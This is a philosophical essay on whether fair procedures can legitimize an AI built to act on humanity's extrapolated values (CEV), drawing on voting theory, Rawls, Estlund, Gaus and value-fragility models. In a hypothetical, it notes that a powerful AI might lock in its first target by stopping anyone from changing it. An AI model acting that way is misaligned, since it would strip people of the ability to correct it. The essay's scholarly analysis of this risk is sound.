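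Barbaro and Kurella's explanation is that voters don't rank parties at random. They tend to like parties close to them on the left–right scale, so few rank a centrist party last. This makes cycles unlikely even in close contests. In the Dutch election of 2017, the centre-left party D66 beat the conservative VVD by only 342 respondents to 327, while the VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368. But a cycle would have required more voters who preferred GroenLinks to the VVD and the VVD to D66, and only about 5% of respondents had that ranking.

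Real ballots give similar results. *BallotRank* (2026) reports that all but two of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States had a Condorcet winner. *Paradoxical Oddities in Two Multiwinner Elections from Scotland* (2023) reports a related result for elections that fill several seats. In all but 18 of 1,079 elections, there was a group of candidates just large enough to fill the seats, each of whom would beat everyone outside the group. The article suggests that paradoxes tend to appear when an election is close and the electorate is conflicted.

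A Condorcet winner is missing more often when the group is small or the choice is unusual. *BallotRank* also examines 22,309 polls from a free online voting service, about 26% of which had no Condorcet winner. Some of the polls without one were probably ties, since even the polls with a Condorcet winner averaged only 33 ballots. Andrew Myers, who runs the service, found cycles in 17% of an earlier set of polls with at least ten votes, but in only 1.2% of those with at least 300 votes.

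Whether one option beats all the others also depends on the kind of option. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) found such a winner in 86% of the rankings in a broad collection, which included sports results, but in only 37% of the rankings of cities. Cities can be good in many different ways, and no left–right scale puts them in order.

So Mackie seems to be right about national elections, at least as contests between the parties on the ballot. But an election offers voters a handful of options, while a legislature writing a budget has infinitely many. Ingham argues that Condorcet winners almost never exist for choices like this. If legislators are setting a single tax rate and each prefers rates closer to their own ideal, the median legislator's ideal rate beats every other. But if they are dividing a budget between three purposes, there is nearly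 always some majority whose members could all do better by trading concessions. Even where a Condorcet winner exists, a tiny change in someone's preferences can remove it.

Mackie objects that democratic politics is stable, whereas the chaos theorems seem to predict that governments will keep changing course. Ingham replies that this confuses two meanings of "cycle". A group can keep the same budget for years even though a majority would have preferred a different one throughout. Majority preferences can therefore be cyclical without policy itself cycling, so stability doesn't show that a Condorcet winner exists.

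The choice of voting rule also matters in national elections that have no cycle. Vicente Fox won the most votes in Mexico's 2000 presidential election, but Barbaro and Kurella's data suggest that he would have lost a two-way contest against any of the other candidates they included. The Condorcet winner, the candidate who would have beaten each of the others, came third. In parliamentary elections under proportional representation, the Condorcet winner was the largest party only 61% of the time.

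Defenders of democratic legitimacy therefore can't rely only on cycles being rare. They also have to explain how a result can bind people when another fair rule would have reversed it. Ingham suggests giving up the idea that voting discovers a collective will. He thinks people who decide a policy directly, in an assembly or a referendum, can have genuine control over it even if there is no such will. But he thinks it is harder to explain what makes government by elected representatives democratic without the idea of a collective will that voting discovers.

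### Rawls's allowed range

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls asked when following a fair procedure is enough to make its result fair. He distinguished cases by whether a separate standard exists for the right result and whether the procedure can guarantee that result.

When people divide a cake, the separate standard for a fair outcome is equal shares, and having the person who cuts the cake take the last piece guarantees it. Rawls called this perfect procedural justice. A criminal trial is imperfect procedural justice. It also has a separate standard, that the court should convict the defendant if and only if he committed the crime, but even a careful trial sometimes gets this wrong.

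Pure procedural justice has no standard for the right outcome apart from the procedure itself. If people freely make a series of fair bets, the resulting distribution of money is fair, whatever it is. Someone who loses money can't complain that a different distribution was the right one, because no distribution was right before they played. But the bets must actually take place. Nobody can take money out of your wallet on the grounds that you might have lost it in a fair game. This requirement makes it harder to justify treating an extrapolated vote that nobody cast as a real one.

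Rawls thought that much legislation involves what he called quasi-pure procedural justice. Principles of justice rule out some laws but often don't select a single best one. It may be unclear, for example, which of several economic arrangements is most just. Rawls held that laws and policies are just if they lie within the allowed range and a legislature has actually enacted them in ways that a just constitution authorizes. He didn't regard this indeterminacy as a defect in his theory.

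This is a good answer to the Junior Woodchucks' cycle. Suppose A is a tent, B is a canoe and C is a camp stove. The troop could reasonably buy any of them, so if the boys have agreed on an order of voting, the winner has a legitimate claim to the money even though a different order would have produced a different winner. Louis's trick is more questionable, because he chose the order to get his way. But that complaint is about how he ran the vote and doesn't show that buying a camp stove is wrong.

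In the example of three people dividing $100, each majority vote followed the rules, but the votes led from a reasonable division to one that left everyone with less. Under this answer, fair votes don't make the last division acceptable if it is outside the allowed range. A quasi-pure procedure therefore needs both fair voting and protection against bad results. For example, a constitution might protect certain rights or require a second chamber to approve bills. Rawls recognized that no constitution can guarantee just laws, so in his terms the political process as a whole is imperfect. He still thought people usually have a duty to comply with unjust laws, as long as the injustice isn't too great.

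People will also disagree about which laws fall within the range. Some citizens will regard a law as one acceptable policy among several, while others will see it as a serious violation of their rights. Rawls's account explains why chance and history may settle a choice between just laws. It helps much less when people disagree about whether both laws are just, which is often what they are voting about.

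### Estlund and the coin flip

The philosopher David Estlund objects in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that if legitimacy required only a fair procedure, flipping a coin would be as legitimate as voting. A coin flip gives nobody an advantage, and it is cheap and hard to manipulate. Yet most people wouldn't want to settle questions of war or criminal law that way, so they must value something about voting besides its fairness.

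If a coin is unfair because it ignores what people think, we could instead collect everyone's ballots and draw one at random, which gives each opinion equal attention. Suppose 95 of 100 villagers vote to keep sewage out of the well and five vote to let it in. Drawing a ballot gives every villager the same chance of deciding, but it leaves a 5% chance of sewage in the well. Counting the votes seems clearly better. The most natural explanations are that the majority is more likely to be right or that more people will get what they want, and both appeal to results.

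Estlund himself thinks a democratic procedure must also tend to produce good decisions. It has to do better than chance, in a way that is acceptable from every reasonable point of view, but he doesn't require each decision to be correct. A jury's verdict after a proper trial can bind a jailer who believes the prisoner is innocent, partly because trials tend to reach the right verdict. If courts decided cases by flipping coins, the jailer would have much less reason to keep the prisoner locked up.

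Estlund doesn't think this supports government by experts, although experts might be even more likely to get things right. In his view, knowing better doesn't by itself give someone a right to rule. He thinks a claim to rule has to be acceptable to all reasonable people, and they disagree about who the political experts are.

Condorcet's jury theorem gives one reason to think majorities could do better than chance. Suppose one of two options is correct, and each voter independently has a 55% chance of choosing it. A majority of 101 voters is then right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 is right about 99.9% of the time. Dowding notes that Riker mentioned a similar conception of democracy, in which voters give their judgments about the common good, but quickly moved on to voting as an expression of preferences.

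The theorem also implies that a majority does worse than a single voter when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If each has a 45% chance of being right, a majority of 101 voters will be right about 16% of the time. Real voters also read the same newspapers and repeat the same mistakes, so their judgments are far from independent. Estlund therefore relies instead on the ability of people who discuss things together to avoid disasters such as famine, genocide and economic collapse, which reasonable people can recognize as bad even if they disagree about much else.

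Estlund's objection to coin flips is strongest when some options are much worse than others, and weak when all of them are acceptable and the group is evenly divided. The Woodchucks could draw lots between the tent, the canoe and the stove without losing anything, and arguably this would be fairer than letting one of them choose the order of voting. So Estlund and Rawls can both be right. A procedure must tend to keep bad options from winning, but it may choose between good ones by chance.

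### Gaus on history

Customary rules about privacy, property and what we owe to strangers mostly developed without anyone voting on or enacting them, and they differ from one society to another. The philosopher Gerald Gaus argued in *The Order of Public Reason* (2011) that such a rule can still have authority over people who would have preferred another.

Gaus imagines people ranking the possible rules on some subject by their own values. A rule is eligible if everyone ranks it above having no authoritative rule on that subject. He also excludes any rule that everyone ranks below the same alternative. This usually leaves several rules, and people disagree about which is best. They could vote or bargain, but they would also disagree about how to do that. Gaus thinks that reasoning together may not narrow the choice further, but that historical events can. If a society happens to settle on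 one eligible rule, everyone has reason to follow it and may demand that others do so too.

A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose Alf prefers rule X and Betty prefers rule Y, and they keep meeting strangers. When both people in a meeting follow the same rule, each gets 3 if they prefer that rule and 2 if they don't. If they follow different rules, both get nothing. Let $s$ be the share of strangers who follow X. Betty expects $2s$ from following X and $3(1-s)$ from following Y, so she does better with X once more than 60% of people follow it. Alf does better with X once more than 40% do.

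While the share of people who follow X is between 40% and 60%, people like Alf and Betty each follow the rule they prefer. If some accident pushes the share above 60%, everyone has reason to follow X, and if it falls below 40%, everyone has reason to follow Y. Betty may know that Y would have won if a few people had behaved differently long ago, but that doesn't give her a reason to follow Y now, when nearly everyone she meets follows X.

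This resembles the reason for driving on whichever side of the road other people use, except that Alf and Betty aren't indifferent between the rules. Because X is eligible, Betty's own values rank it above having no rule, so Alf isn't simply imposing his values on her when he asks her to comply. If a society settled on a rule that made some people the servants of others, the servants could rank it below having no rule. The rule would then be ineligible, and the society's having settled on it wouldn't give it authority.

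The weak point in Gaus's account is how easily a rule can qualify as eligible. Having no rule about property might be so bad that people would accept a very unequal one instead. If the rich used their power to make society settle on the eligible rule that suited them best, the poor would have a complaint that they wouldn't have if society had settled on it by accident. Gaus's account can show that the poor have reason to comply for now, but not that they have no reason to press for a different eligible rule.

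### Whether people accept what they should

Rawls, Estlund and Gaus all ask what people ought to accept. How willing people are to accept a decision is a separate, empirical question. A crowd may refuse to obey a legitimate court order, or cheer a general who had no right to seize power.

Many researchers have thought that fair procedures also make people more willing to accept decisions they dislike. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues tested this in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2016) with 27 experiments in Sweden, mostly on high school students. In 18 of them, participants read about a policy, such as a ban on religious symbols in schools, and gave their own opinion of it. They then read that citizens in a referendum, local politicians or expert administrators had made the decision. In most of these experiments, the researchers chose at random whether to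 tell participants that the policy had passed.

The other nine took place in real classrooms. The researchers gave each class about $290 on average, and the class had to decide whether to donate it to Doctors Without Borders or spend it on a celebration. The students discussed this for about 20 minutes, and then the class decided by a randomly assigned procedure. In all the experiments, participants said how fair they thought the process was and how willing they were to accept the decision.

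In all 27 experiments, participants' acceptance of a decision depended more on whether they got the outcome they wanted than on the procedure used. In the first experiment, which had 312 adults, a favourable outcome raised acceptance by 0.397 on a scale from 0 to 1. Holding a referendum instead of leaving the decision to experts raised it by 0.097. Across all 27, the effect of a favourable outcome ranged from 0.113 to 0.526 and was always statistically significant. The effect of the procedure ranged from −0.041 to 0.175 and was significant in only seven.

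The researchers then repeated the test with 1,001 Swedish adults from a randomly recruited panel, using a real controversy about whether towns could ban begging. A favourable outcome raised acceptance by 0.416. Deciding by referendum instead of through elected politicians raised it by 0.024, which wasn't statistically significant.

Procedures seem to matter so little partly because people judge them by their results. In 25 of the 27 experiments, participants who got what they wanted thought the process had been fairer. As in earlier research, people who thought a process was fair were more willing to accept the decision. But a government can't easily win over the losing side with a fair process, because losing makes the same process look less fair.

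Two of the experiments compared representatives chosen by lottery with elected ones, which bears on Estlund's coin flip. How the representatives were chosen had no significant overall effect on acceptance. Estlund could reply that acceptance is irrelevant to his argument, since people might willingly accept a procedure that tends to make terrible decisions. The lottery also chose only the representatives, who then made the decision themselves.

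Most of the experiments compared procedures that were all fairly decent, so they don't show that people would accept any procedure. In one classroom experiment, the researchers openly interfered in some classes by making the students vote again in favour of the option that had lost. A neutral vote raised acceptance by 0.135 compared with the interference, one of the largest effects of any procedure, but a favourable outcome raised it more, by 0.249. The experiments also measured reactions to a single decision, and Esaiasson and colleagues think fair procedures might build trust in government over a longer period.

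## Whether democratic legitimacy carries over to extrapolated values

A defender of CEV could answer the charge of arbitrariness by comparing extrapolated values to laws. If a legislature votes fairly and the result falls within Rawls's allowed range, nobody may ignore the law just because another fair vote would have gone differently. By the same reasoning, if an AI extrapolates people's values fairly and reaches an endpoint within the acceptable range, its builders may act on that endpoint, even though another path would have led elsewhere.

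This argument only tries to show that the endpoint is legitimate, not that it has the authority to settle what people should value. It fails if an extrapolation lacks whatever makes contingent votes legitimate. Voters take part in elections and can reverse the result later, and constitutions and courts limit what the majority may do. Most people also inherit their voting rules, whereas someone would have to design the first extrapolation from scratch.

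### Nobody casts a vote

In an extrapolation, a computer predicts what people would want, and nobody votes. Ronald Dworkin raised a similar problem in 1975 for Rawls, who had defended his principles of justice by arguing that people would choose them if they didn't know their own place in society. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". If someone would have agreed to a rule, she presumably would have had reasons, and those may also be reasons to enforce it against her, but the fact that she would have agreed adds nothing to them.

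Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, illustrates the objection with a man who weeds your garden without asking and then demands $25, saying you would have agreed to pay that if he had asked. Even if he is right, you don't owe him the money.

CEV is even further from a real agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* points out that many theories rely on what a better informed and more impartial version of you would agree to, and you might have refused the same terms. This is like the man with the $25 bill saying you would have agreed after studying horticulture for a century. Idealized people may also not share our problems. If perfectly rational and informed people had no religious beliefs, for example, they wouldn't need freedom of religion themselves, so their agreement might be a poor guide to rules for people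 who do.

Stark defends a limited role for hypothetical agreement. She thinks it can show that a principle is justified, because actual people have reason to accept what suitably idealized people would choose. But it doesn't oblige anyone to obey or entitle a state to use force. Obligation and the right to use force need a separate argument. Rawls, for example, relied on a natural duty to support just institutions. Similarly, a patient's excellent reasons to have an operation don't make it voluntary if she refuses and the surgeon goes ahead.

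This isn't enough for the democratic analogy, because a powerful AI would be acting on people, not just recommending principles to them. Path dependence also threatens the more modest use of hypothetical agreement, which is to reveal the reasons people have. If people would agree to A after hearing the arguments in one order and to B after hearing them in another, their agreement to A may reveal little except the order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a related worry of John Thrasher's, that when the imagined parties to a contract choose in stages, the result can depend on the path and make no sense to them as a choice. The Junior Woodchucks' vote doesn't have this problem, because if they agreed on an order of voting and then voted, they have committed themselves, whether or not the result reveals anything about their reasons.

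Defenders of CEV can reply that it was never supposed to rest on consent, since Yudkowsky describes its purpose as helping people. In one of Arbital's examples, a friend asks you for orange juice, but the fridge has only lemonade, so you bring her that. You can do this without claiming that she agreed to lemonade. Helping can also involve chance. If two people want different juices and you can only bring one, you should look for a juice they both like. If there isn't one, Arbital suggests flipping a coin, which is still about as helpful as you can be.

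But people can refuse help. Yudkowsky says that if Fred has heard a friend's argument and still disagrees, Fred's decision stands, and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He says this because humans are bad at extrapolating each other's volitions and too fond of interfering in other people's lives in the name of helping them. He thinks a superintelligence needs different rules. He considers giving Fred a genie that warns him about a deadly wish and then grants it anyway hardly better than shooting him.

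These two reasons might not apply to an AI that predicts people very well and has no urge to meddle. But another reason to respect Fred's refusal is that it is his life. That reason hardly matters when an AI prevents a disaster that almost everyone already wants to avoid, but it matters a great deal if the AI is going to turn the world into something that present people can't understand and would reject.

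Yudkowsky guesses that people would want CEV to provide emergency first aid to civilization and leave most of humanity's decisions alone. He also expects CEV to turn into direct voting once people are wise enough that their decisions match their volitions. Until then, the extrapolation can override their votes. Few people would call a government democratic if it promised to respect election results only once it judged the voters wise enough.

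### Can the procedure correct itself?

People who lose an election can try again at the next one, which makes losing easier to accept. A powerful AI might make its first target permanent, if only because it could stop anyone from changing it.

Some votes are irreversible too, since no later election can bring back soldiers who died in a war. But CEV's defenders have a better answer, that the programmers' definition is only a first draft. The AI would replace it with whatever people would prefer, which could be a better way of extrapolating wishes, a constitution, a legislative procedure, or something that isn't an AI at all. Yudkowsky contrasts this with proposals to give an AI four great moral principles, which include no way to correct the principles if they are wrong. Under CEV, the rules change if people are horrified by them, or in advance if the AI predicts that people will be.

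Whether this removes a bias in the first draft depends on which replacement that draft would select. In the earlier example, the ballots of 100 voters elect A by first places, B by the Borda count and C by an instant runoff. If A, B and C are themselves those three voting rules, in that order, each rule elects itself. A group that starts by counting first places will vote to keep doing so every time, even though 60 of its 100 members rank that rule last.

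Yudkowsky suggested checking whether one of the possible final definitions obviously stands out. Here the Borda count might stand out, since it would beat each of the others in a two-way vote. But choosing the winner of the two-way votes is a fourth rule, and the practice of counting first places gives the group no reason to adopt it.

A procedure can still correct a bias if the people it includes come to see the bias as a mistake. In 1959 Swiss men voted by about two to one against letting women vote in national elections, and in 1971 they approved it by about the same margin. But Swiss women campaigned in the years between. People left out of an extrapolation can't campaign inside it, so unless the AI also models their protests, they depend on what the included people would come to think without hearing from them.

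### Rights, judges and vetoes

Most democracies limit what the majority can do, but CEV starts with no such limits. Yudkowsky considers a case where only 20% of people care about fairness, even after extrapolation. The other 80% might let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them, since the 80% would lose nothing. They might also exclude the 20% from the next round. Yudkowsky says this is a real possibility, as he understands CEV.

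When a questioner said this made him uncomfortable, Yudkowsky refused to write in a bill of rights. He argued that an AI can only learn about inalienable rights from people who believe in them, so programmers who wrote their own list would be imposing their morality on everyone else. He thought if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He guessed that extrapolated humanity would add a bill of rights itself, perhaps one that bound every later system even if people changed their minds. In that case, CEV could be harder to revise than an ordinary constitution.

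Constitutions can contain terrible mistakes. The US Constitution originally prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808. But it would be odd to conclude that the country should have started without a bill of rights. Programmers could perhaps write a provisional list of rights that later rounds could repeal. Yudkowsky worries that rules like this are harder to remove than to add. Leaving them out is also risky, because people excluded in the first round may have no say in the second, while people stuck with a mistaken right can usually still argue about it.

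The method of combining wishes also affects how safe minorities are. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* considers an AI that must choose any option that would beat every other in a one-on-one vote among billions of extrapolated humans. If 51% of them agree about everything, whatever they like best wins every vote, however horrible it is for the other 49%. In actual politics, majorities tend to change from issue to issue, so most people are on the winning side some of the time.

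CEV gives extra weight to strong wishes partly for this reason. According to the Arbital article, a small group of people who feel strongly about animals could probably stop animal cruelty, because hardly anyone else would care much about continuing it. But giving power to minorities can also go badly wrong. In the original version of Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, delegates bargain with each other, and each has some chance of becoming dictator if the bargaining fails. In a note added to the article in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with pointing out how dangerous this is.

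Suppose an empty universe is worth 0 and 99% of people want the same heaven, which is worth 1 to each of them. The other 1% want to create a hell that is worth −100 to everyone else. If bargaining fails, a lottery decides whose wishes are carried out, so the 99% can expect 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01. Because this is worse than an empty universe, they would do better to hand over every resource in exchange for a promise not to create hell. The 1% could therefore take the whole future even though the lottery gives everyone an equal chance.

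CEV's designers have mainly considered vetoes rather than rights. Yudkowsky's Last Judge can stop the AI but can't change the outcome. However, if the programmers can try again after each veto, they can influence the future by rejecting outcomes until they get one they like. Yudkowsky would allow about three tries. Choosing between three outcomes gives the programmers $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits of influence over the future, while choosing between sixteen gives them 4 bits.

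A Last Judge is a poor substitute for a court. A court can strike down one law and leave the others in place, it normally has to give reasons, and people harmed by a law can challenge it. The Last Judge can only accept or reject the whole future. If that future is wonderful for nearly everyone but terrible for a small minority, the minority's only hope is that the judge will reject it for their sake, giving up the benefits to everyone else.

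The veto Arbital would give to the extrapolated contributors is all-or-nothing too. It is meant for a case where 90% of extrapolated humanity would keep rights for themselves but let people own and hurt artificial people. Arbital would weight the contributors by how much they contributed, so they look rather like an upper house with seats for investors. Arbital defends the veto by arguing that fairness doesn't require people to run something they would regret having built. That seems right, and it justifies letting the builders refuse, but it gives no veto to an outsider who would be just as horrified.

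Arbital's fallback leaves out wishes that would ignore everyone else's. This is meant as poetic justice, since anyone who thinks it is fine to act unilaterally can hardly complain when others do it to him. Democracies are more generous, in that a thief can still call the police when someone robs him. Under the fallback, a person could lose his say because he would misuse power he will never have, and he would then have to rely on other people's concern for him.

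### Whose wishes count

Someone also has to decide whose wishes the first draft will extrapolate. Yudkowsky wants to avoid giving people a motive to fight over that decision. He imagines a man called Dennis who thinks he should own the world. Other people may advise the programmers about Dennis, but the programmers will delete each adviser's own name from the advice, so nobody can recommend himself and hardly anyone will recommend Dennis.

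He also imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are cautious enough to worry that they might be wrong. He wouldn't want them to write their own principles into an AI, so he concludes that he shouldn't write in his. They wouldn't want him to extrapolate only the values of people like himself, and they couldn't expect him to extrapolate only those of Muslims, so he thinks they would tell him to include the whole world.

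Arbital adds that if Alice wants the AI to follow her extrapolated wishes instead of Bob's, she needs to give Carol a reason to agree, and Carol would rather have her own wishes included. It therefore treats extrapolating everyone's wishes as a Schelling point, an option people can converge on without bargaining because it stands out.

A commenter on the Arbital article doubts that any option stands out enough. One person might want equal weight for everyone now alive, another for every creature whose wishes an AI could plausibly extrapolate. Others might want to include all humans who have ever lived, or future generations, or to weight people by their present influence. The commenter says that if the aim is to avoid conflict, it would be more natural to give each person just enough influence to remove any reason to obstruct the project. Equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of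 almost every researcher, investor and regulator. If 1,000 insiders could otherwise share control of the AI equally, including eight billion people on equal terms would cut each insider's share by a factor of eight million.

Insiders who only want happy, normal lives might not mind, because the AI could make everyone rich. The commenter accepts this, but points out that many people also care about what happens beyond their own lives. Those wishes compete for resources however rich everyone is.

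*Moral Alignment*, a forum discussion about aligning AI with the interests of all sentient beings, contains a similar dispute. One participant argued that whose values go into CEV is a question of who has to cooperate to get it built, not of who matters morally. On this view, nobody has to coordinate with animals, and people who care about animals can protect them through their own extrapolated wishes. Another replied that heads of state and employees of AI companies would then get far more than an equal share, and said they knew of no bargain that had given everyone in the world equal weight. The first answered that a complicated division would be harder to agree on and to check in the AI's instructions, and that people might start racing to build the AI first instead of settling the argument. Both could be right, since equal weights may be the only rule simple enough to prevent a race,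 but the most powerful people may still refuse them.

Bargaining power also can't explain why Arbital's article includes all living humans. The article excludes animals and the dead partly because they can't withdraw their support from the project. Small children and uncontacted tribes can't either, but it includes them, mainly because ignoring powerless living people would be rotten. It also excludes animals because humans can add them later if that turns out to be right. If including them from the start were a mistake, they might outvote humans and make it permanent. However, the article admits that similar reasoning would let the contributors extrapolate only themselves and trust their own generosity towards everyone else.

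Democracies have the same problem, since people can't vote on who may vote until someone has decided who may take part in that decision. In most countries the rule arose by historical accident, and Gaus's account explains how such a rule can still bind people who would have preferred another. There is no such custom for AI yet. Giving every living person equal weight could become one, but only if actual people came to accept it. A prediction that they would accept it after enough reflection faces Dworkin's objection again.

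### Fair principles and true ones

The philosopher Iason Gabriel starts from actual moral disagreement in "Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment" (2020). He argues that the central task is to find fair principles for AI that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to find the true moral principles. He considers three approaches: looking for principles that different moral traditions already share, such as human rights; combining people's views democratically; and asking which principles people would choose if they didn't know their position in society. The first two can use views that people actually hold, while the third again relies on a hypothetical agreement.

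Even if people agree on a fair procedure, an AI might not follow it well. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that the AI might pursue an imperfect measure of what people agreed on, and that people might know too little about what it is doing to supervise it. The second problem seems especially bad for extrapolation. Ballots can be recounted if voters distrust an election result, but no human could check by hand what humanity would want after a million years of thought.

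Even a procedure that works as intended can have an unjust result. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that AI systems trained to win the approval of a group of raters are aligned with that procedure but not necessarily with justice. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) separates alignment from legitimacy in another way, using "legitimacy" to mean that the people who live under a system accept its power as justified. It cites social media as evidence that a useful system can lack this acceptance and provoke a backlash. The Swedish experiments measured this kind of acceptance, which is separate from whether an AI's target is good or just.

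Suppose that people around the world approved a procedure for extrapolating their values, with protection for minorities and a way to reverse mistakes. The procedure leads to A, although another run would have led to B. The builders might then be entitled to go ahead with A, mostly because actual people had agreed to the procedure beforehand. But this wouldn't show that A is better than B. Someone could accept the decision while still preferring B, just as she might accept a tax she voted against.

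Yudkowsky takes this attitude to his own proposal. He writes that "A CEV has no moral authority", and that if he disagreed with it, he would have no obligation to move his opinions towards it. The disagreement might mean that he had missed something, or that the extrapolation had gone wrong. He would prefer the AI not to show people its reasoning, so that they have to work out their own philosophies.

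Builders of a CEV can be content with this, because they need permission to act more than they need proof that their target is right. But this doesn't help idealizing subjectivists, who are trying to explain what is valuable for each person. If the Woodchucks vote fairly for the tent, the troop may buy it, but the vote doesn't make a tent more valuable to a boy who wanted the stove.

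## Why small differences in values might ruin the outcome

The case for an acceptable range assumed that different endpoints can all be good enough. Value fragility is the claim that slightly different values, when optimized very strongly, lead to outcomes of very different worth. If it is true, two endpoints could look almost the same, yet one could lead to a wonderful world and the other to a worthless one. The acceptable range might then be so small that people who left their endpoint to chance would usually miss it.

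### Losing one value

Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future without "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" would contain almost nothing of worth. He seems to mean by "metamorals" the standards people use to criticize and revise their morals. He asks us to imagine a mind that has nearly all of human values but lacks one thing.

If the missing value is boredom, our wish not to do the same thing over and over, the mind might work out the best possible experience and replay it forever. Or it might want all the right feelings without caring whether they are about anything real. It would feel that it had made a great discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, without having done any of these things. Yudkowsky also imagines a mind that makes real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them, though he admits he isn't sure this is possible.

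He thinks more than one value is like this, but not every value. *In Praise of Boredom* puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of a list of things without which the future would lose most of its expected value. But he thinks we might want to be friends with aliens who had evolved only the few things on that list. So even on his view, values could differ from ours in many other ways without ruining the outcome.

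Yudkowsky argues that endless repetition is pointless only by human standards, so a superintelligence need not see it that way. Any intelligent agent has a reason to explore, because it might find a better option. But most possible agents would explore only as much as was useful, and then repeat the best thing they had found. Wanting novelty for its own sake is an accident of human evolution, so an agent without that desire wouldn't be making a mistake that more intelligence could correct.

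Yudkowsky would welcome a civilization of beings whose pleasures and aims he could never understand, but he doesn't expect one to appear unless someone with the power to shape the future wants it to.

### Averages and products

Whether one missing value ruins the outcome depends on how values combine. Suppose a world's worth depends on ten components, each scored from 0 to 1. One world scores 0.9 on all ten, while another scores 1 on nine and 0 on the last.

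| | Average | Product | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.9 |
| Nine at 1, one at 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

If a world's worth is the average of its component scores, the two worlds are equally good, and both are excellent. If it is the product, the missing component makes the second world worthless, and ten slight shortfalls reduce the first world's worth by nearly two thirds. If it is the lowest score, losing a component completely is still ruinous, but slight shortfalls do little harm. So someone could agree with Yudkowsky about all his examples, which involve complete losses, and still deny that slight errors are ruinous.

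*No Easy Eutopia*, from the research group Forethought, uses a toy model to show how demanding the product rule is. In the model, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, each factor averages 0.5, but the expected value of the future is $2^{-5}$, about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the alternatives scores only 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48.

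These numbers depend on the model's assumption that the components are multiplied together. Multiplying seems right for consciousness, since joy and friendship arguably need someone to experience them. But an otherwise perfect world without music would be missing something and still hardly be as bad as no world at all, so multiplying seems wrong for music. A mixed rule might be more realistic, such as multiplying consciousness by the average of the other nine components. Losing consciousness would then reduce worth to 0, while losing music would reduce it only to 8/9, or about 0.89.

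The position of zero on each scale also matters. If the dullest possible world still scores 0.5 for novelty, losing as much novelty as possible halves the product instead of reducing it to zero.

### How optimization separates values that agree

People who worry about fragility usually worry about more than missing values. They think strong optimization can turn even a subtle difference into a huge one. Carlsmith says in *An even deeper atheism* (2024) that the closest thing to a formal argument for this he has seen is extremal Goodhart, a version of Goodhart's law. Goodhart's law is the observation that a stand-in for what you want tends to stop being a good guide once you optimize for it.

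The argument starts with two value systems that agree about familiar choices. Such agreement is common, because people form their moral views by thinking about these choices and reject views that get them wrong. Forethought gives the example of wellbeing, which might consist in good experiences, in satisfied preferences, or in a list of goods such as friendship and knowledge. Which theory is right makes little practical difference at the moment, because on any of them we can help people by giving them money, education or healthcare.

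A powerful enough agent could choose from a much larger set of options, most of them unlike anything people have encountered. Nobody has checked the two value systems against these options, so there is less reason to expect them to agree. For example, a very advanced civilization could create beings that live in permanent bliss without knowledge or friends. Their lives would be close to ideal if only experience matters, but close to worthless if friendship and knowledge are what matter.

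A strong optimizer also searches this larger set for the option that scores highest on its own values, which is likely to be an extreme case where the two value systems no longer agree. If their scores are unrelated in such cases, we should expect the best option on one system to be about as good on the other as a random arrangement of matter, which most people would consider worthless.

Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland it doesn't matter which line you take, since they all go the same way. After West Oakland, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

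As Carlsmith says, this argument isn't conclusive, because we still need to know when and why the agreement would break down. Competition for resources is one possible reason. An optimizer that maximizes only pleasure will leave out friendship if the same resources could produce more pleasure in some other way. But if friendship happened to produce the most pleasure for the resources used, the optimizer would produce a great deal of both.

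### A formal model

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines when a difference in values leads to disaster. In its model, researchers train an agent, make sure its values resemble human values in some specified way, and then let it optimize the world. Each state $x$ of the world has a score $f(x)$ under human values and a score $g(x)$ under the agent's values. Any $g$ that resembles $f$ in the specified way is a proxy for $f$.

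An optimizer changes a probability distribution over states by an amount that depends on its power, $k$. At $k=0$ nothing changes. As $k$ increases, the expected value of $g$ never falls, and in the limit all the probability moves to states where $g$ is at or arbitrarily near its maximum. For example, the Boltzmann optimizer multiplies the probability of each state by $e^{kg(x)}$ and then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

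Cross and colleagues call $g$ *η-catastrophic* if, for every optimizer and every starting distribution, the expected value of $f$ ends up no higher than η as $k$ goes to infinity. If η is the lowest value that $f$ can approach, they call $g$ *catastrophic*.

Such a disaster can be hard to foresee because the agent may make things better while its power is low. Imagine 1,000 states that are equally likely at first. Humans give 999 of them scores spaced evenly from 0 to 0.9, and the agent gives them the same scores. Humans score the last state 0, but the agent scores it 1. With a Boltzmann optimizer, expected human value rises from 0.45 at $k=0$ to about 0.78 at $k=10$, where the bad state has a probability of about 2%. At $k=100$, the bad state is almost certain, and expected human value is below 0.001.

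The simplest version of the model has finitely many states, and the researchers limit the share of them on which $f$ and $g$ differ. If humans don't consider any state perfect, and don't value all states equally, a single disagreement can be catastrophic, because the agent could rank the worst state highest. Cross and colleagues give the example of a railway junction with two switches. It is best to let both trains go straight on, and if both turn, they crash. An agent could agree with humans about three of the four settings and still think the crash was best. A junction with 20 switches would have over a million settings, and the researchers would have to get them all right.

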